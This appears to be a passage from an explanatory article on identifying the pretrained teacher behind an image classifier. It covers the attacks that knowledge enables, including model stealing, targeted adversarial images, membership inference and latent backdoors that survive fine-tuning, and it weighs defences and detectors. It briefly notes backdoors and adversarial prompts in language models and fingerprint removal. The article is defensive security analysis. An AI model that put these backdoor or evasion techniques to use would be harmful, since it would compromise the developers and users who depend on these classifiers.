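| Text | Multiple-choice questions (*Stemma*) | A language model from the same family | 160, plus some to choose a prompt format | Can't show which model came first |
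| Probabilities of supplied text | TRACE-Edge (Ogawa and colleagues) | The parent of each language model in a known set | Every example text, for every model | Requires all the models and a list of possible training tasks |

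## What an identified teacher lets an attacker or an investigator do

An attacker who knows a student's teacher may find it easier to copy the student, design images that it will mislabel or find out what was in the training data. An investigator can use the same knowledge to enforce a licence or warn people about a flawed teacher. Chen and colleagues suggested most of these uses but tested only two, copying a student and detecting a backdoored teacher.

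The value of identifying the teacher depends on how much better an attack works with the right teacher than with a plausible wrong one. Without the test, an attacker could still assume that a classifier came from a popular network such as ResNet18, or try an attack with several candidates and see which one succeeds.

### Copying the student

In model stealing, an attacker sends many images to a service, records the labels it returns and trains a copy on the labelled images. The copy can be measured by its accuracy, the share of test images it labels correctly, or by its fidelity, the share on which it agrees with the original, whether or not the original is right. If the shop's classifier labels a certain slipper "shoe", a copy that labels it "slipper" gains accuracy but loses fidelity.

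Knowing the teacher should help an attacker. If the developer froze the copied layers, the attacker can download them and only has to learn the head.

Chen and colleagues tested this on four CIFAR10 classifiers, built from AlexNet, ResNet18, VGG16 and VGG19. They tried to copy each classifier starting from each of the four networks, with three different heads, and also trained a copy from scratch for comparison. They queried the classifiers with training images from CIFAR100, which resemble the CIFAR10 photos but do not overlap with them, and trained the copies on the top-1 labels alone.

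Copies built from the right teacher had clearly higher accuracy and fidelity than those trained from scratch. With 10,000 queries or more, they also did better than copies built from the wrong teachers. They still worked fairly well when their heads differed from the original's. But these results are plotted without exact numbers, so it is hard to say how much worse the attacker's copy would have been after a wrong guess.

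An attacker who has already collected 10,000 labels can also find the best starting point without any fingerprinting pairs. They can train a copy from each candidate on 9,000 of the labels, then see which copy agrees most often with the other 1,000. A gap of five percentage points on 1,000 labels would usually be clear. For seven candidates, this saves the 700 queries of a label-only test and requires training only six more copies. For 1,000 candidates, it saves 100,000 queries, ten times as many as the theft uses.

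Identification is more useful before the attacker commits to stealing the model. With 700 queries, the attacker can learn whether a service probably contains a frozen public network, and then decide whether to send another 10,000 to copy the model.

### Causing chosen mistakes

The right teacher matters more when an attacker wants a student to give a particular wrong answer. Wang and colleagues did this with a search much like the one for a fingerprinting pair. The attacker starts from a source photo x, such as their own face, and chooses a target photo t, such as the face of someone with access to a building. The search changes x until the teacher gives it nearly the same feature vector as t:

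$$x' = \arg\min_{\tilde{x}} \lVert F(\tilde{x}) - F(t) \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(\tilde{x}, x) < P$$

The limit P keeps the change too small for a person to notice. The researchers measured the change, d, with DSSIM, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects how different two images look to people, and set P between 0.003 and 0.01. As with a fingerprinting pair, a close enough match gives x′ the target's label on a frozen student. The attacker can prepare the image without querying the student.

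The researchers tried this on 1,000 random pairs of source and target photos for each of their four tasks. They also tested the easier goal of causing any wrong label, for which the attacker could choose the best of five target photos.

| Student's task | What the developer trained | Chosen wrong label | Any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | New last layer only | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | New last layer only | 95.9% | 100% |
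| Traffic signs | Everything after the tenth layer | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers | All layers | 1.1% | 37.25% |

Ordinary adversarial images, designed to fool the teacher itself, caused mistakes in the same students less than 0.3% of the time. Both kinds of image were made using the right teacher, so this comparison shows the advantage of matching features, not of knowing which teacher was used.

The closest evidence on what happens when an attacker has the wrong teacher comes from Sabour and colleagues' similar images, which often fooled other networks, but usually not into choosing the intended class. This suggests that an attacker who only wants to cause errors might succeed with a guessed teacher, but one who wants to pass as a particular person needs the right one. However, Sabour and colleagues' networks all had the same classes, so the rates could differ for students with new classes.

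The attacker also has to know how much of the teacher the student copied. On the face task, images that matched features at layer 13 or deeper succeeded more than 88.4% of the time. The rate fell to 1.2% at layer 10 and earlier, where features are harder to match with an invisible change. For traffic signs, success peaked at layer 10, the last frozen layer, and was lower at earlier and later layers.

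An attacker may not need a separate identification test. With seven candidate teachers, they can make one altered image from each, send all seven to the student, and see from its answers whether any worked. This takes seven queries, compared with 70 for Wang and colleagues' score-based test or 700 for the label-only one. Identifying the teacher first makes sense if a failed attempt would raise an alarm, as it might at a door with a face scanner, and the attacker can query the same model somewhere safer. It also makes sense for someone who plans many attacks on one service.

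### Students built from public tutorials

Wang and colleagues also tested whether ordinary developers would produce vulnerable students. They trained students by following the transfer-learning tutorials for Google Cloud ML, Microsoft's Cognitive Toolkit (CNTK) and PyTorch, identified each student's teacher from the student's scores, and then attacked the student. The table shows how often the attack images received the intended wrong label.

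| Tutorial | Teacher | Student's task | What they trained | Limit on visible change | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud ML | InceptionV3 | 5 kinds of flower | Last layer | 0.001 | 96.5% |
| Microsoft CNTK | VGG16 | 102 kinds of flower | Last layer | 0.003 | 99.4% |
| PyTorch | ResNet18 | Ants and bees | Last layer | 0.001 | 88.0% |
| PyTorch | ResNet18 | Ants and bees | All layers | 0.001 | 87.4% |

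The last row is surprising because the same attack almost never worked on the flower student in the main experiment, and all of that student's layers had changed too. The researchers explain that the PyTorch student trained for only 25 passes at a low learning rate, so its weights barely moved. The attacker's task was also easier because, with only two classes, every mistake produces the chosen wrong label.

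For the Microsoft result, the researchers switched from ResNet18 to VGG16 and froze the copied layers, whereas the tutorial retrains every layer by default. A model trained with that default would probably have been harder to attack.

The researchers trained these student models themselves on the tutorials' example data. They ran Google's procedure on their own computer rather than on Google's cloud service, and did not attack any customer's model. They noted that Google advertised customers who had deployed models this way, which could help an attacker choose targets. The experiment shows that following the standard instructions of 2018 could produce a vulnerable classifier, but it does not measure how many companies were running one.

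Sometimes a guess is good enough. Google's tutorial offered only InceptionV3 as a teacher, so anyone who knew that a developer had followed the tutorial could name the teacher, though not its release.

### Finding out what was in the training data

Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular example was in a model's training data, which can reveal private information. If a hospital trained a classifier only on scans of patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's scan was in the training data reveals that they have the disease.

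*Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning in the Wild* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) tests whether an attacker can tell which images a student was trained on. The attacker first trains a "shadow" model on similar images. Because they know which images the shadow model learned from, they can train a second classifier to recognise how that model's scores differ between training images and new ones. They then apply this classifier to the real student's scores.

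The teacher was a ResNet20 trained on Caltech101, a collection of object photos. The researchers made three students from it by retraining all its layers. The table shows the AUC for telling training images from new ones, where guessing gives 0.5.

| Student's task | Teacher's training images | Student's own training images | Student's own images, with a different network as the shadow model |
|---|---|---|---|
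| CIFAR100 | 0.522 | 0.954 | 0.947 |
| 102 kinds of flower | 0.528 | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Faces of 83 people | 0.495 | 0.998 | 0.977 |

The students revealed a lot about their own training images but almost nothing about their teacher's. For the last column, the attacker used VGG16 for the shadow model, although the student was a ResNet20. This lowered the AUC by at most 0.03, so knowing the teacher's architecture helped an attacker very little. The test doesn't cover an attacker who knows nothing about the teacher, because the researchers had trained the VGG16 on Caltech101 too. The attack used the student's scores, so it would need changes to work on a service that returns only one label.

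Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, found that an attacker who can see a student's internal features can learn something about its teacher's training data. They froze the first three of five parts of a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and retrained the rest for three tasks. They then compared each student's internal features with those of a shadow model to judge whether an image had been in the teacher's training data. Their judgments were correct 58.1% of the time for a CIFAR100 student, 63.2% for a flower student and 72.8% for a cat-or-dog student, compared with 50% for guessing.

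Freezing more layers made the leak worse. On the cat-or-dog task, the attack's accuracy was 63.7% with two parts frozen, 66.4% with three and 80.9% with four. The figure for three parts is lower than the 72.8% in the main test, although the two set-ups appear to be the same, so the exact values may not be reliable. Zou and colleagues found that the student's own data became harder to detect as they froze more blocks, so freezing seems to protect the student's training images while exposing the teacher's.

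However, Wu and colleagues' attack adds little for someone trying to identify a public teacher. An attacker who can see the student's internal features could probably recognise the teacher from them. Once they know its name, they can download the teacher and test it directly. Zou and colleagues achieved an AUC of 0.906 on Caltech101 this way. An attacker would discover little from a teacher trained on ImageNet, because the images are already public. The risk is greater for a model that a hospital or company trained on private data and then published.

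### Inherited backdoors and other weaknesses

In 2019, Yao and colleagues described a "latent backdoor" that an attacker hides in a teacher's early layers. After a developer builds a student on those layers, the student gives any image with a certain pattern a label the attacker chose. According to Jin and colleagues, the attack worked 99% of the time when the developer left the relevant layers frozen, but 0% when the developer retrained every layer.

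Full retraining no longer guarantees safety. Jin and colleagues made a backdoor that stays inactive in the published encoder and starts working only after a developer fine-tunes it on clean data. In one test, they prepared the encoders with one collection of satellite photos, then fine-tuned all the layers on another. They counted how often the trigger changed a different label into the attacker's chosen one:

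| Encoder | Labels changed to the attacker's choice |
|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 87.46% |
| CLIP | 48.91% |
| DINOv2 | 39.74% |

The trigger also worked on 54.98% of images in a single test with LoRA, though that figure includes images that already belonged to the chosen class.

The attacker has to anticipate the student's task. A backdoor prepared for photos of house numbers changed 45.22% of labels on a student trained for that task, but only 0.04% on one trained for handwritten digits. Both tasks have the same ten digits as classes, so even a modest change in the kind of image can be enough to disable the backdoor.

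An attacker who planted the flaw already knows the teacher and needs to find its students. Fingerprinting pairs could help, but sending a few images with the trigger would be an easier and more direct test. Knowing the teacher is more useful to a defender, who doesn't know the trigger and has to decide how to look for it. Two general detection tools flagged none of Jin and colleagues' five published ResNet50 encoders. A specialised tool, CLIP-Inspector, flagged all five backdoored CLIP models, and after repair the trigger worked on only 2.15% of images. A defender who knows a student came from CLIP would know to try it.

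Ogawa and colleagues describe a similar benefit for language models. They cite a 2026 backdoor detector by Zhong and Raghunathan that needs the base model's weights and works less well without them. They also cite a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues on adversarial prompts, which are texts optimised to make a model misbehave. Prompts optimised on a base model worked better on its fine-tuned versions than prompts optimised on unrelated models did. The study is direct evidence that an attacker does better with the right base model than with a wrong guess, although it tested language models, not classifiers.

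### Enforcing licences and recalling flawed teachers

The owner of a public model could try to make it traceable by adding a watermark before release, a hidden signal that should survive in copies. Chen and colleagues describe an arms race in which researchers keep finding ways to break such schemes, and suggest fingerprinting as a complement. Fingerprinting works on models that are already public because the owner doesn't have to change them.

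A match means something different in each kind of investigation:

| Purpose | What a match contributes | What the investigator still has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcing a licence | A reason to ask the developer for the model file and records | That the developer had no permission, and that the source was this model and not a relative |
| Tracing misuse | A link between a service and the owner's model | What the service does, and who built it |
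| Recalling a flawed teacher | A service whose operator should receive a warning | That the flaw survived the student's training |
| Checking a contractor's work | Support for the contractor's account of the base model | That the contractor did the agreed training |

Telling a teacher apart from its relatives matters most in licence disputes. Suppose a company fine-tunes ResNet18 slightly and publishes the result under a licence that forbids commercial use, while the shop builds its classifier on the original ResNet18, which has no such condition. Pairs made on the company's version could still match very well on the shop's classifier, because both models came from the same original. The match would be evidence that the models are related, but it wouldn't establish that the shop had breached the licence.

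Ogawa and colleagues argue that an investigator needs to know which of two related models was derived from the other. A recall requires this too, because flaws pass only from a parent model to its children. Their method for finding the direction can't work from labels, but an investigator can at least test both the original and the modified version, and check which of them existed when the developer built the student. If both match the student equally well, the labels can't show which one was the teacher.

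Identifying the teacher doesn't establish whether the developer had permission to use it. The developer may have a private agreement with the owner, or may have bought the classifier from a supplier without knowing what it contained. Ogawa and colleagues note that wrong records can also have innocent causes, such as a third party re-uploading a model.

A match may be most useful as grounds for asking for the model file. If the developer froze the copied layers, millions of weights in the file will be identical to the teacher's, far too many to agree by chance. Identical weights are much better evidence than matching labels, though they can't distinguish the original teacher from a derivative that left the same layers unchanged.

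A teacher's owner should use a lower threshold for a recall than for a licence claim, because a mistaken warning does less harm than a false accusation. Suppose the owner of a flawed teacher tests 1,000 services, 100 of which contain it. If the test finds 80 of those and wrongly flags 5% of the other 900, the owner will have a list of 125 services, 45 of them unaffected. An unnecessary warning would waste a little of those 45 companies' time, but a false accusation could damage their businesses.

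The 20 affected services that the test missed are a bigger problem. A tester is most likely to miss students whose developers heavily retrained the copied layers, and Jin and colleagues' backdoor can survive that retraining. A low matching proportion therefore does not show that a company's classifier is safe. The owner should also publish a warning, so that developers who know which teacher they used can check for themselves. If the trigger is known, a developer can test for the flaw directly by adding the trigger to some images and seeing whether the labels change.

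### How an undisclosed model came to light

Cursor's undisclosed use of Kimi K2.5 was discovered without a statistical test, by one account from a model name in the API's responses. The product generates text and code, so the discovery could not have come from a classifier's labels. A statement from Moonshot settled the licence question, which outside queries could not have done.

Kuditipudi and colleagues used statistical evidence to expose an error in the public record of Pythia-2.8b-deduped. But that was a research model, not a commercial product, and their method can't work from a classifier's labels.

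The evidence for label queries comes from students that researchers built themselves, so the researchers could check every answer against a known teacher. An investigator of a commercial service usually can't check this way until the developer admits the source or hands over the model file. They should first read the service's documentation and look for model names in its responses and error messages, which takes a few minutes and can give a more specific answer than hundreds of image pairs. If they find a name, image pairs made on that model can test whether the classifier contains it.

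## Reducing the exposure and measuring whether it worked

An owner who wants to hide the teacher can alter incoming images, change the copied layers or restrict what the API accepts and returns. Chen and colleagues tested random cropping and a form of retraining on 21 CIFAR10 students, three for each of their seven candidate teachers. They concluded that both defences are effective.

| Defence | Students' mean accuracy | Identified with last-block pairs | With second-last-block pairs | With third-last-block pairs |
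|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5% | 21 of 21 | 20 of 21 | 15 of 21 |
| Random cropping and resizing | 72.3% | 13 of 21 | 11 of 21 | 10 of 21 |
| Retraining away from the teacher's features | 79.1% | 7 of 21 | 5 of 21 | 5 of 21 |

They don't compare these results with guessing, but the binomial distribution gives a rough comparison. A tester who picked one of the seven teachers at random would average 3 correct answers in 21. The chance of guessing 13 or more correctly is less than one in a million, so cropping clearly left the teachers exposed. The chance of guessing 7 or more correctly is about 2%, so some trace of the teacher probably survived retraining too.

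The 2% figure assumes the students are independent. If the attack tends to succeed or fail on all three students from a teacher together, 7 of 21 amounts to between two and three teachers out of seven, and random guessing would get at least two right 26% of the time. The retraining result is close enough to chance to be promising, but the experiment is too small to show that the defence works.

### Cropping and other changes to the image

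In the cropping defence, the service keeps a randomly placed part of each image, covering 85% of its area, and enlarges it to the original size. A square crop of a 224-pixel image is about 207 pixels wide. A shoe in a photo becomes about 8% larger and moves slightly, but the student can usually still recognise it.

A synthetic input is more fragile because its match depends on having exact pixel values in the right places. In the earlier three-pixel example, candidate A adds the first two pixels, so the photo (3, 1, 2) and the synthetic input (1, 3, 2) both have the features (4, 2). Suppose the service cuts off the first pixel and stretches the other two back to three by inserting their average between them. The photo becomes (1, 1.5, 2) and the synthetic input becomes (3, 2.5, 2). A's first feature is now 2.5 for the photo and 5.5 for the synthetic input, so they no longer match.

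Resizing also blends neighbouring pixels, which changes a photo little because those pixels usually have similar values. Neighbouring pixels in a noise-like synthetic input can differ widely, so blending removes some of the detail that produced the match.

The owner doesn't have to retrain anything, but the defence lowers accuracy for every customer. A fall of 5.2 percentage points means about one extra mistake in every 19 images. The size of the fall depends heavily on the task. Wang and colleagues tested a related defence that deletes random pixels, classifies three such versions of the image and takes a majority vote. They measured its effect on their chosen-wrong-label attack, not on identification. On the face student, deleting about 40% of the pixels cut the attack's success from 92.6% to 30.3% and the student's accuracy from 98.55% to 91.4%. On the iris student, deleting only 2% lowered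 accuracy from 88.27% to 51.93%.

A tester who knows about the defence can prepare for it. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker could include the random deletion in the search for an image, which would make the result more robust. The same should be possible with cropping. If t₁ to t_n are random crops, the tester looks for an image that matches the photo on average across all of them:

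$$x' = \arg\min_{\tilde{x}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert F(t_i(\tilde{x})) - F(t_i(x)) \rVert_2$$

Chen and colleagues did not test this. The only response they tried was making pairs at earlier blocks, which was unlikely to help against cropping because early features depend closely on the positions of edges and textures. So 13 of 21 is the result against a tester who hasn't adapted to the defence.

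### Moving the student's features away from the teacher's

Wang and colleagues' other defence retrains all the student's layers while forcing its features to differ from the teacher's. If F is the teacher's feature extractor and F′ is the student's retrained version, the objective is:

$$\min\ \text{CrossEntropy} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{x} \lVert w \circ (F'(x) - F(x)) \rVert_2 > D$$

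Cross-entropy, the usual measure of classification error in training, is summed over the student's training images. The vector w gives more weight to features with larger connections to the next layer, and ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The owner can raise the threshold D until accuracy becomes unacceptable.

Chen and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty:

$$\min\ \text{CrossEntropy} - \lambda \cdot \text{distance}, \quad \lambda = 10^{-6}$$

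This is simpler to train, but it doesn't guarantee any minimum distance. The constraint does, as long as the training satisfies it.

The 2018 version protected students well against the attack that aims for a chosen wrong label. That attack's success rate fell to 30.87% on the face student and 12.6% on the iris student. The face student's accuracy dropped from 98.55% to 95.69%, while the iris student's rose from 88.27% to 91.0%. The attack that only has to cause some mistake still succeeded more than 91% of the time on both. Retraining the face student took two hours, compared with several minutes for normal training.

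The defence also defeated Wang and colleagues' score-based identification test. The true teacher's images gave average Gini coefficients above 0.9846 on both students, whereas a value near zero would have revealed the teacher. For the 65-class face student, the maximum possible value is 0.9846 to four decimal places, so that student put almost all the probability on one class.

But ordinary fine-tuning also made that test fail on the traffic-sign and flower students, which had no defence. The Gini result therefore doesn't show that the distance requirement added any protection.

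The 2022 result has the same problem. Chen and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they note that the defence retrains every parameter and "may work like fine-tuning". To separate the two effects, they would have needed a third group of students, retrained in the same way but with λ set to zero.

The defence also sacrifices more accuracy than the comparison with frozen students suggests. Its 79.1% is slightly better than their 77.5%, but ordinary fine-tuning on CIFAR10 gave an average across the seven teachers of 87.3% with the last block retrained and 92.4% with the last five blocks retrained at a low learning rate. An owner with enough data to fine-tune would therefore lose 8 to 13 percentage points by using the defence instead.

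Distance from the teacher is also an imperfect target. If retraining doubled every feature, the student's features would be far from the teacher's, but two images with identical feature vectors in the teacher would still have identical vectors in the student. To hide the teacher, retraining has to separate images that the teacher maps to the same features.

The owner could aim for this directly by making fingerprinting pairs on the teacher and training the student to give the two images in each pair different features. This might work only on the owner's own pairs. *FIT-Print* (2025), which presents a different fingerprinting method, reports a similar attempt. Someone who had reused a model fine-tuned it on test images they had made themselves to unlearn the fingerprint, but failed without the original developer's images. The owner should then test the student on pairs made from photos not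 used in the retraining.

### Whether stronger searches defeat retraining

Chen and colleagues suggest that a tester could counter the defences by matching the two images at several layers at once. They expected this to take much more computation and left it for later work. Geng and colleagues have since built a similar idea into *UniReFP*, which aligns the features of each group of images at several layers. Making 100 images for a classifier took them 44 to 117 seconds, while the 2022 method took 213 to 275 seconds in the same study. The two searches differ in other ways too, but matching several layers is evidently practical. Geng and colleagues did not test their method against either of the 2022 defences.

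They did test the 2022 method on copies of a ResNet18 classifier that someone had modified to hide their origin. The copies kept the original classes, and the test was whether they scored higher than independently trained models. The table gives the AUC on three datasets:

| Modification | AUC of the 2022 method |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.000 on all three |
| Removing 10% to 90% of the weights | 1.000 on all three |
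| Adding random noise to the weights, then fine-tuning | 1.000 on all three |
| Removing 70% of the weights, then fine-tuning | 0.928–0.996 |
| Distillation into another network | 0.409–0.630 |

Light retraining or pruning is unlikely to hide the teacher. But these figures may overstate how much fine-tuning a fingerprint survives, because the copies continued training on their original task, and a student learning a new task can change much more. Further training on the same task should change a network's features little, and the new images would barely alter its batch-normalisation averages.

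Distillation reduced the test's accuracy to roughly chance. To use it, the shop would train a new network to imitate its classifier and deploy that network instead. If the new network starts from random weights, it contains none of ResNet18's layers. The shop would need many more images than its thousand product photos, but they could be unlabelled because the existing classifier would label them. The new network might still be less accurate, and distillation would not necessarily release the shop from ResNet18's licence.

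Research on removing fingerprints from language models mostly concerns secret responses that a developer planted in the model, known as backdoor-based fingerprints. *MEraser* (2025) describes a two-stage fine-tuning process that removes them without access to the secret prompts and preserves the model's general performance. An image classifier's natural fingerprint is harder to remove without harming the model, because it comes from the copied layers that the model uses to classify images.

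*A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) is closer to the natural case. It identifies models by internal patterns associated with refusing harmful requests. These patterns survived fine-tuning, compression and merging, but were vulnerable to attacks that break the model's safety training, which alters the behaviour the fingerprint comes from.

### What the API can do

The simplest change is to return a label without scores. This won't hide a frozen student's teacher, but it forces the tester to use a method that needs more queries and is more likely to produce a false match.

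Limiting queries helps mainly when the tester has many candidate teachers. Chen and colleagues identified 95% of the undefended students using ten pairs for each of seven candidates. This takes 80 queries if the tester sends each photo only once, so a tester limited to 100 queries a day could finish in one day. Using 50 pairs per candidate would take four days with seven candidates and more than 16 months with 1,000. A tester with several accounts could work faster, and a strict limit might also inconvenience customers.

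The service could also try to recognise synthetic inputs. The best recent evidence comes from *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026), which studies a different kind of query, used by a model's owner to check that a hosting company hasn't secretly altered the model. A company that had altered it would want to recognise these queries so that it could answer them with the original model and give everyone else the altered one.

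Hoque and colleagues trained detectors for five such methods, using the model's scores and internal features and, in some cases, statistics of the image itself. Detectors trained on examples from the method in use caught 96% to 100% of its queries on average. Detectors trained only on the other four methods still caught at least 98% of the queries from three of the five methods, but only 54% from PublicCheck and 66% from MiSentry. They also found that much of what made the queries detectable was traces left by the way they were made.

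Synthetic inputs probably contain such traces too, since they often look like noise. An owner can make thousands of examples with the published method and train a detector on them. But a tester can design images to evade the detector. When Hoque and colleagues kept the features of their queries close to those of ordinary images, detection fell to 60% with a detector trained on that method and 25% with one that wasn't. The disguised queries were hardly better than ordinary images at revealing tampering. Disguising fingerprinting pairs might weaken them too, but this experiment doesn't measure how much.

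The detector has to examine the pixels or the early layers. On a frozen student, a synthetic input made on the true teacher has almost the same final features as an ordinary photo, so a detector that used only those features or the resulting scores would let it through. Such a detector would be more likely to block images made on the wrong candidates. If the API returned an error for each blocked image, the tester could identify the teacher by seeing which candidate's images got through.

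Returning a normal-looking label is therefore safer than returning an error. Suppose the shop's API answers "shoe" whenever it detects a synthetic input. If the detector catches every synthetic input and the student labels 20% of the tester's photos "shoe", every candidate will match on 20% of pairs. But customers will sometimes get the wrong answer, even if nobody ever runs the test. Hoque and colleagues' detector for an unknown mix of the five methods flagged 3.3% of genuine images. At that rate, a shop receiving 10,000 photos a day would mislabel up to 330 of them.

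Detectors for strange images also won't catch tests that use ordinary photos, such as the shared-mistakes test that Godinot and colleagues describe. That test works only if the suspect model has the original classes, so it doesn't work on the shop's student. But an owner who deploys a public classifier unchanged can't rely on filtering to stop it.

Wang and colleagues also proposed combining several students with different teachers and letting them vote, but gave no results. A simple calculation suggests that voting would not hide the teachers. Suppose three ten-class students, built on teachers A, B and C, give a photo the same label. For a synthetic input made on A, A's student repeats that label, while the other two choose at random. The majority vote, with ties broken at random, gives the original label 43% of the time, compared with 10% for an input made on an unrelated candidate teacher.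 All three teachers would stand out, and the owner would have to pay to run three models.

### Testing a defence before relying on it

An owner can measure the exposure by running the identification test on their own classifier. The published defence results cover 21 student models from one dataset, so they are a poor substitute for a test on the owner's own task.

1. Choose at least seven candidate teachers, including the real one and its closest relatives.
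2. From each, build students for the real task in three versions: without the defence, with ordinary fine-tuning and with the defence. The fine-tuned version should use the same training settings as the defended one.
3. Make pairs for every candidate from photos not used in training. Use several depths, and include a search designed to beat the defence, such as one that averages over random crops.
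4. Query every student and record how often the true teacher comes first, its matching proportion, the gap to the next candidate and the student's accuracy on ordinary images.

With seven equally common teachers, guessing identifies the right teacher for one student in seven on average. The table shows how much a test of each size can establish if the students are independent. The last column gives the 95% upper limit on the true identification rate when the tester does no better than guessing.

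| Students in each version | Correct by guessing | Correct answers that guessing reaches less than 5% of the time | Upper limit if the result equals guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 3 | 7 or more | 33% |
| 70 | 10 | 16 or more | 23% |
| 140 | 20 | 28 or more | 20% |

Even a result of 3 out of 21, which looks perfect, would be compatible with a tester whose true success rate is one third. The owner should add teachers as well as students, because students of one teacher tend to give similar results. At two hours each, retraining 140 defended students would take about 12 days on one machine. Testing a cropping defence takes much less time, because the same students can be queried with and without it.

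The average can hide a bad result for the owner's actual classifier, so the owner should also test that classifier with several separate sets of photos. If its real teacher comes first every time, the defence has failed for that classifier, even if it hides the other teachers.

Even when the identification rate is low, the student's labels can reveal information about its teacher. For example, the true teacher might regularly rank second, which would let an attacker narrow a long list of candidates to two. The owner should also check how often the true teacher passes the threshold that a cautious accuser would use. Godinot and colleagues suggest a suitable measure, the share of real copies detected when the threshold wrongly flags only 5% of unrelated models.

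### Whether to hide the teacher at all

Keeping the teacher secret protects an engineering choice and makes some attacks harder to prepare. But it offers little protection when only a few teachers are plausible, because an attacker can try them all. An owner worried about such attacks should measure their success directly. For example, Wang and colleagues' retraining made attacks that aim for a chosen wrong label less successful, even though the attacker knew which teacher the student came from.

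These defences also obstruct people with good reasons to identify the teacher, such as model owners enforcing a licence and investigators tracing a flawed teacher. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* points out that when a fine-tuned model produces harmful content, it is hard to establish who is responsible without knowing which model it came from.

Hiding the teacher prevents customers from checking whether a recall affects the classifier, so they depend on the shop to notice it. The shop can still act on a recall because its developer knows that the classifier contains ResNet18, but it may miss the recall if the developer leaves without recording the teacher's name.

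Many builders should probably disclose the teacher. A builder that uses an ordinary public network loses little by naming it, and avoids both the loss of accuracy that comes with hiding it and the suspicion that an undisclosed model can attract. Hiding the name could also breach the teacher's licence if it requires attribution. Secrecy is easier to justify when choosing the teacher took expensive research or when the classifier controls something an attacker wants, such as entry to a building. An owner who keeps the name secret can still record the teacher's exact version, checksum and licence, and share them in confidence with customers and auditors who need to check for recalls.
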